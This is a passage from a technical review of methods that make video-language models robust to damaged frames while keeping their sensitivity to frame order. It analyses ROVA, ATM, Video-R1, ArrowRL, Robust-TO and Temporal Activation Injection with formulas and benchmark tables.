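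PLLaVA-34B fits a narrower version of this explanation, in which a model uses the frames but not their order. It resists ordinary damage about as well as any open model in INFACT and shows no clear sign of using order, but its reaction to captions shows that it does use the frames. NVILA-8B shows the same pattern less strongly. PLLaVA-13B, VideoLLaMA2-7B and ShareGPT4Video-8B also make little use of order, but they aren't especially robust, since damage makes them lose between a fifth and a quarter of their right answers. ShareGPT4Video-8B was among the best models in Wang and colleagues' test of dropped and shuffled frames, and its low temporal sensitivity in INFACT may explain this result.

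Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Tarsier-34B make some use of frame order and are the two models most easily disturbed by damage to the video. InternVL3-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B are similarly or more sensitive to order, yet they have some of the highest Resist Rates among the open models, so failing to use the video is a poor explanation for their robustness. It explains the robustness of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash even less well. These two probably keep their answers because they can still recognize what the damaged frames show.

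## Can a model be made robust without teaching it to ignore order?

A model can probably be made robust without teaching it to ignore order. ROVA, the training method introduced with PVRBench, makes models much better at answering questions about damaged video. It shuffles frames and rewards the model for giving the same answer anyway, but the shuffling seems to contribute only a little of the gain. ROVA's developers didn't test whether the trained models still react to order. Other methods reward the opposite response to shuffling, or leave the order alone and help the model find clear frames.

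### How ROVA trains a model

He, Boo and Yoon start by making a damaged copy of each training clip. The software picks one of PVRBench's four groups of disturbances at random, lays a matching mask over the frames and puts the frames in random order. If $\pi$ is the new order and $P_t$ the mask at position $t$, the damaged clip is

$$V' = \{f_{\pi(t)} \odot P_t\}_{t=1}^{T}.$$

The masks are new each time, so the model can't just learn a fixed set of them.

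Next, the model compares its answers to the clean and damaged clips and labels each example easy, informative or difficult. Training skips easy examples if the model's confidence is above 0.8. Difficult ones go into a buffer, and the model reassesses them every 50 steps, up to three times. On average, this removes about 6% of examples as too easy and postpones 7% as too hard.

The model then earns a reward for being right and for being consistent. If $a$ is its answer to the clean clip, $\tilde a$ its answer to the damaged one and $y$ the right answer, the reward is

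$$R = F + \mathbf{1}[a = y] + 0.3\,S + 0.7\cdot\mathbf{1}[\tilde a = a].$$

$F$ is 1 if the output has the required format. $S$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the reasoning about the damaged clip matches the reasoning about the clean one. GPT-4o judges both kinds of match.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question, here eight, and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Each answer $j$ gets the weight

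$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

One weakness is that the model also gets a reward for repeating a wrong answer it gave on the clean clip. He, Boo and Yoon tried comparing the damaged clip's output with a correct one whenever the clean clip's answer was wrong, but accuracy on disturbed video was slightly lower, at 0.46 instead of 0.47.

### How much does it help?

The table shows accuracy on PVRBench before and after training with ROVA.

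| Model | Disturbed, before | Disturbed, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-13B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Embodied-R-7B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gains 14 points on disturbed video and now loses 11% of its clean score to the disturbances, down from 35%.

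These are the paper's main results, but other sections give different scores for the same model. The discrepancy matters most for the comparison with ordinary GRPO on clean clips, which shows whether any reinforcement learning would have helped as much. ROVA is ahead by 8 points in one table and 6 in another, so it's fairly clear that ROVA adds something, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Some of the gain could also come from better guessing. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on questions about computer-generated collisions. On 105 test questions, its accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.9% with the video and from 17.1% to 27.6% with no frames. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model may mostly have learned to give a valid answer when it had no frames. ROVA similarly improves Qwen2.5-VL-7B by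 2 points when the video is easy to see and 14 when it is hard to see. Testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a black screen before and after ROVA training would show how much of the 14-point gain doesn't depend on the video.

There is better evidence that ROVA's benefits transfer. He, Boo and Yoon trained Qwen3-VL-13B on two groups of disturbances at a time and tested it on the others. They also trained it with cruder masks made of fixed shapes or random pixels.

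| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on crude masks | Trained on other disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Occlusion | 0.35 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.52 |
| Camera motion | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Weather | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The model scored 0.52 on occlusion without having trained on it and 0.50 after training on it, so ROVA isn't just teaching models to cope with particular effects. But the same software generates all these effects, and GRAPE-Bench has shown that results in artificial weather can be a poor guide to results in real weather.

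### What does the shuffling teach?

Shuffling frames can change the correct answer to a question about order, so rewarding a model for giving the same answer teaches it to ignore order. The easiest way for the model to stay consistent is to answer from the objects in view and from what usually happens. The same habit made models repeat the plausible order of events when videos had been rearranged.

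He, Boo and Yoon tested what each part of ROVA contributes. The reward for consistent reasoning helped the most, followed by discarding easy examples, while shuffling gave a smaller gain. However, they measured these gains by overall accuracy, which could rise even if the model got worse at questions about order.

PVRBench does have such questions. About 11% of the questions in its indoor source ask in what order objects appear, and some of the drone questions ask what the drone did after a particular movement. But the results for each type of question appear only on radar charts, without exact scores. More importantly, answering these questions correctly on ordered video doesn't show that a model's answer would change if the frames were reordered. Measuring Yang and colleagues' Temporal Sensitivity Score before and after ROVA training would test that directly.

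The harm may be smaller than the reward alone implies. When shuffling makes a question unanswerable, the sorting step should label the example difficult and set it aside. That only works if the model detects the problem. A model that relies on learned patterns instead of the frames' order would give two matching answers and label the example easy. Keeping each shuffled frame's original timestamp would also help, since the model could then work out the true order, but ROVA's equations only describe moving the frames.

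The paper also mentions a "temporal reward" and a separate group of answers to shuffled clips. Both sound like Video-R1's method, which rewards the use of order, but neither appears in ROVA's reward formula. If the training included them, they would discourage the model from ignoring order.

### Rewarding a model for noticing

Chen, Zhu and Kong (2023), in *ATM*, took the opposite approach and trained a model to be unsure when the frames were out of order. Let $p_y$ be the probability the model gives the right answer on the ordered clip, and $\hat p_j$ the probability it gives option $j$ on the shuffled one. For an order-sensitive question, the loss is

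$$L = -\log p_y - H(\hat p), \qquad H(\hat p) = -\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j.$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when all options are equally likely. Training lowers the loss by making the model confident on the ordered clip and uncertain on the shuffled one. Chen and colleagues call the entropy term a confusion loss and apply it only to questions with words such as "before", "after" or "when", which make up about half of the NExT-QA training set.

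The confusion loss raised test accuracy on NExT-QA from 56.2% to 57.0%. It also raised the benefit of seeing the full clip rather than only the middle section from 3.3 to 5.1 points. When Chen and colleagues applied the loss to every question, that benefit was only 3.7 points, which supports treating the two kinds of question differently. But more than half of the increase from 3.3 to 5.1 came from lower accuracy when the model saw only the middle section, and a model can benefit from a full clip without using its order. Chen and colleagues didn't test the model on shuffled or corrupted clips.

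Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R1*, put the comparison into the reward. Their model answers the same question several times with the frames in order and several times with them shuffled. If $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the shares of right answers in the two groups, each right answer to the ordered clip earns a bonus of

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.3 & \text{if } p \ge \tilde p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

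The text says that $p$ has to exceed $\tilde p$, but the formula also pays the bonus for a tie.

### One question under all three objectives

Suppose a video shows a woman feeding a cat, opening a window and then watering a plant. A model is asked, "What did she do after opening the window?", and the options are watering the plant, feeding the cat, sweeping the floor and making a phone call. Shuffled frames still show that she fed the cat and watered the plant, but not which she did after opening the window, so the model should divide its answers between those two options.

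The table compares three models that always answer correctly when the frames are in order. For ROVA, we assume that the reasoning matches fully when the answers match and not at all when they differ.

| Answers to the shuffled clip | ROVA's average reward (higher is better) | ATM's loss (lower is better) | Video-R1's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the plant | 3.00 | 0 | 0.3, or 0 if ties don't count |
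| Half plant, half cat | 2.50 | −0.69 | 0.3 |
| Evenly over all four | 2.25 | −1.39 | 0.3 |

ROVA gives the highest score to the model that ignores the shuffling. ATM favors models that respond to it, but scores highest the one that also treats sweeping and phoning as possible, even though the frames rule them out. Video-R1 rewards the sensible response, but its formula gives the same reward to the model that ignores order.

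Video-R1's bonus may have little effect. As Sadhu and Cooper point out, only reward terms that vary within a group of answers affect GRPO, and every right answer in a Video-R1 group gets the same bonus. If six of eight answers are right and the rewards otherwise differ only by correctness, the right answers get a weight of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, with or without the bonus. The bonus can make a difference only when something else in the reward varies, such as the extra 0.2 that Video-R1 gives right answers of a suitable length. The fact that Video-R1 loses less accuracy on damaged video than its base model is therefore weak evidence that the temporal reward helps.

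Training on explicit order tasks doesn't reliably teach models to use frame order either. In one of Sadhu and Cooper's training recipes, models put shuffled groups of frames back in order and judged whether clips ran forwards. Across all their models, recipes and test sets, they calculated 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of ordered over shuffled frames, and 38 included zero. But each test had only about 100 to 300 questions, so they could easily have missed an advantage of a few points.

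*Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* uses a more direct reward. Its method, ArrowRL, rewards answers that match the reference and differ from the model's answer for the reversed clip. If the reversed clip shows someone picking up a cup, "placing the cup on the table" gets a higher reward than the vaguer "arranging the cup". In a later comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ArrowRL raised scores by 1.6 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks about time but lowered the score on the more general MVBench by 1.8 points.

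None of this rules out training a model to be both robust and sensitive to order. The simplest change to ROVA would be to drop the shuffling but keep the masks and the consistency reward, or to shuffle only when the question doesn't depend on order. Looking for "before" and "after" isn't enough to identify the questions that do. Xiao and colleagues found that models can often answer questions with those words from the objects in the options.

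### Choosing clear frames instead

Robust-TO, the system that He, Choi and Yoon built, uses neither damaged nor shuffled clips in training. It has the model check the quality of each frame before relying on it. The first step gives frame $f$ a disturbance score,

$$d(f) = \frac{d_{\text{blur}}(f) + d_{\text{bright}}(f) + d_{\text{occl}}(f)}{3}.$$

The blur score is high when brightness changes little between neighbouring pixels. The brightness score measures how far the frame is from middle grey, and the occlusion score is the share of pixels without a clear edge. The system rescales each score within the video, so the best frame gets 0 and the worst gets 1.

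It then ranks the frames by

$$s(f) = (1 - d(f)) \cdot \text{sim}(f, q),$$

where $\text{sim}(f, q)$ is how well the frame matches the question $q$. A frame with a reliability, $1 - d(f)$, below 0.55 is out however relevant it is.

The model splits the question into parts and sends each to a suitable tool, such as an object detector, a motion tracker or a text reader. If the frames are blurred, it uses a captioning tool instead of the object detector, which needs sharp outlines. The confidence in each result is the tool's own confidence multiplied by the average reliability of the worst third of its frames.

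Finally, the model sorts the results into three tiers by reliability. High-reliability evidence decides the answer, medium-reliability evidence counts only if it agrees with the high-reliability evidence, and low-reliability evidence is a last resort. In one dashcam example, an ordinary model misread a number plate from blurred frames, while Robust-TO read it correctly from clearer ones.

In He, Choi and Yoon's tests, average accuracy on the four drone tasks falls from 57.3% on clean video to 54.3% on damaged video, a loss of 3.0 points. The 56.4% they report for clean video is an average over eight tasks, so comparing it with the damaged-video score understates the loss as 2.1 points.

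| System | Base model | Clean, four tasks | Damaged, four tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-TO | Qwen3-VL-7B | 57.3% | 54.3% | 3.0 |
| Video-R1 | Qwen3-VL-7B | 52.0% | 48.5% | 3.5 |
| Robust-TO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.6% | 47.1% | 3.5 |
| Video-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.0% | 38.7% | 4.3 |

Most of Robust-TO's lead over Video-R1 is already present on clean video, but selecting frames seems to make it more robust. In a test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, damage to the video lowered the system's score by 5.6 points when it used all 32 frames and by 3.6 when it selected among them. Selection also cut the time per question from 244 to 158 seconds, which is still far too slow for a live assistant.

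It's less clear that the disturbance score itself is any good. He, Choi and Yoon report that it gave much higher accuracy (53 to 56%, depending on the damage) than two standard measures of image quality, NIQE and BRISQUE. But their main results for the same base model are only 46 to 48%. BRISQUE averaged 47.8%, so if the main results are right, BRISQUE did at least as well as the disturbance score.

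Robust-TO doesn't appear to make models worse at judging order. On questions about the order in which objects appear, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.8% untrained, 56.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.0% with Robust-TO. All three scores are for clean video, because the test on damaged video left these questions out.

### When does choosing frames fail?

The test with damaged frames suits this approach because it corrupted only a random 40 to 60% of the frames in each video, leaving plenty of clean ones to choose from.

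If fog or a dirty lens affects every frame, selecting frames can't help, and rescaling the scores could do harm. For example, if three badly blurred frames have raw blur scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, rescaling within the video turns these into 0, 0.5 and 1, so the first frame is scored as perfectly sharp. The system would then treat evidence from that frame as more reliable than it is, which is the mistake it is meant to prevent. Keeping the raw scores as well would at least let it detect that the whole clip is poor.

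Selection can also remove the only frame that shows an important event. Fast movement causes motion blur, so the frame in which a player hits the ball is often blurrier than those before and after it. If its reliability is 0.4, the system drops it, even if no other frame shows the hit. The tiers add to this risk because the system discards correct evidence from a blurry frame if it contradicts the clearer frames. Robust-TO also samples only one frame per second, so it may have no second view of a brief event.

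The three scores can also misjudge frames. A clear sky has few edges, so it looks occluded, while a truck covered in lettering has many edges and looks fine even if it hides the relevant car. He, Choi and Yoon acknowledge that their score misses objects hidden behind a clear foreground. Sensor noise should also mislead the blur score, because it creates sharp changes between pixels that make a frame look less blurred. Yet Robust-TO scored 54.0% under noise, about the same as under other kinds of damage, so its robustness to noise probably comes from something other than the blur score.

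### Strengthening the sense of order without training

In *Before It Fades*, Shin, Ro and colleagues (October 2026) present a method intended to improve how an already trained model uses frame order. They ran clips forwards and backwards and compared the model's internal vectors at the last input token, just before it answers. For questions about time, the difference between the two grew through the layers, peaked in the middle to late ones and then shrank. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it peaked at layer 20 of 28.

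This helps explain a result described earlier for the same model. By layer 18, Sethuraman and colleagues could no longer read a clip's direction from its last video token. The information apparently remained in the model, since it was still building up at the end of the prompt.

The method, Temporal Activation Injection, takes the difference at the peak layer $s$ and adds it back in later layers:

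$$\tau = h_s^{\text{forward}} - h_s^{\text{reversed}}, \qquad h_l' = h_l + \beta\, w_l\, \tau \quad \text{for } l > s.$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector at the last token in layer $l$, $\beta$ sets the overall strength, and $w_l$ shrinks in line with the measured fading. The model must also process the reversed clip, but only up to layer $s$.

On TempCompass, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 75.6%, with larger gains on questions about order (75.8% to 79.7%) and changing attributes (77.2% to 83.8%). Qwen3-VL-8B gained only 0.9 points overall and InternVL2.5-8B gained 2.7. Scores on MVBench hardly changed. When Shin and colleagues subtracted the vector instead of adding it, accuracy fell by 27 points on order questions but changed by less than 1 point on questions about actions and speed. So the vector matters for questions whose answer depends on direction, though by layer 20 it may partly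 represent the answer the model is about to give and not just the order of events.

The gains held when Shin and colleagues varied the sampled frames, the number of frames and the wording of the questions, but they didn't test corrupted video. The method can only amplify what the model has picked up, so it can't help if fog hides the movement in every frame. If the damage changes from frame to frame, reversing the clip also reverses the damage, and the difference could carry some of its effect into the answer.

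The same measurement could help show whether ROVA training teaches a model to ignore order. It needs no training and only about 50 clips with questions about time. A much lower peak after ROVA training than before would mean the model had learned to ignore order as well as fog.
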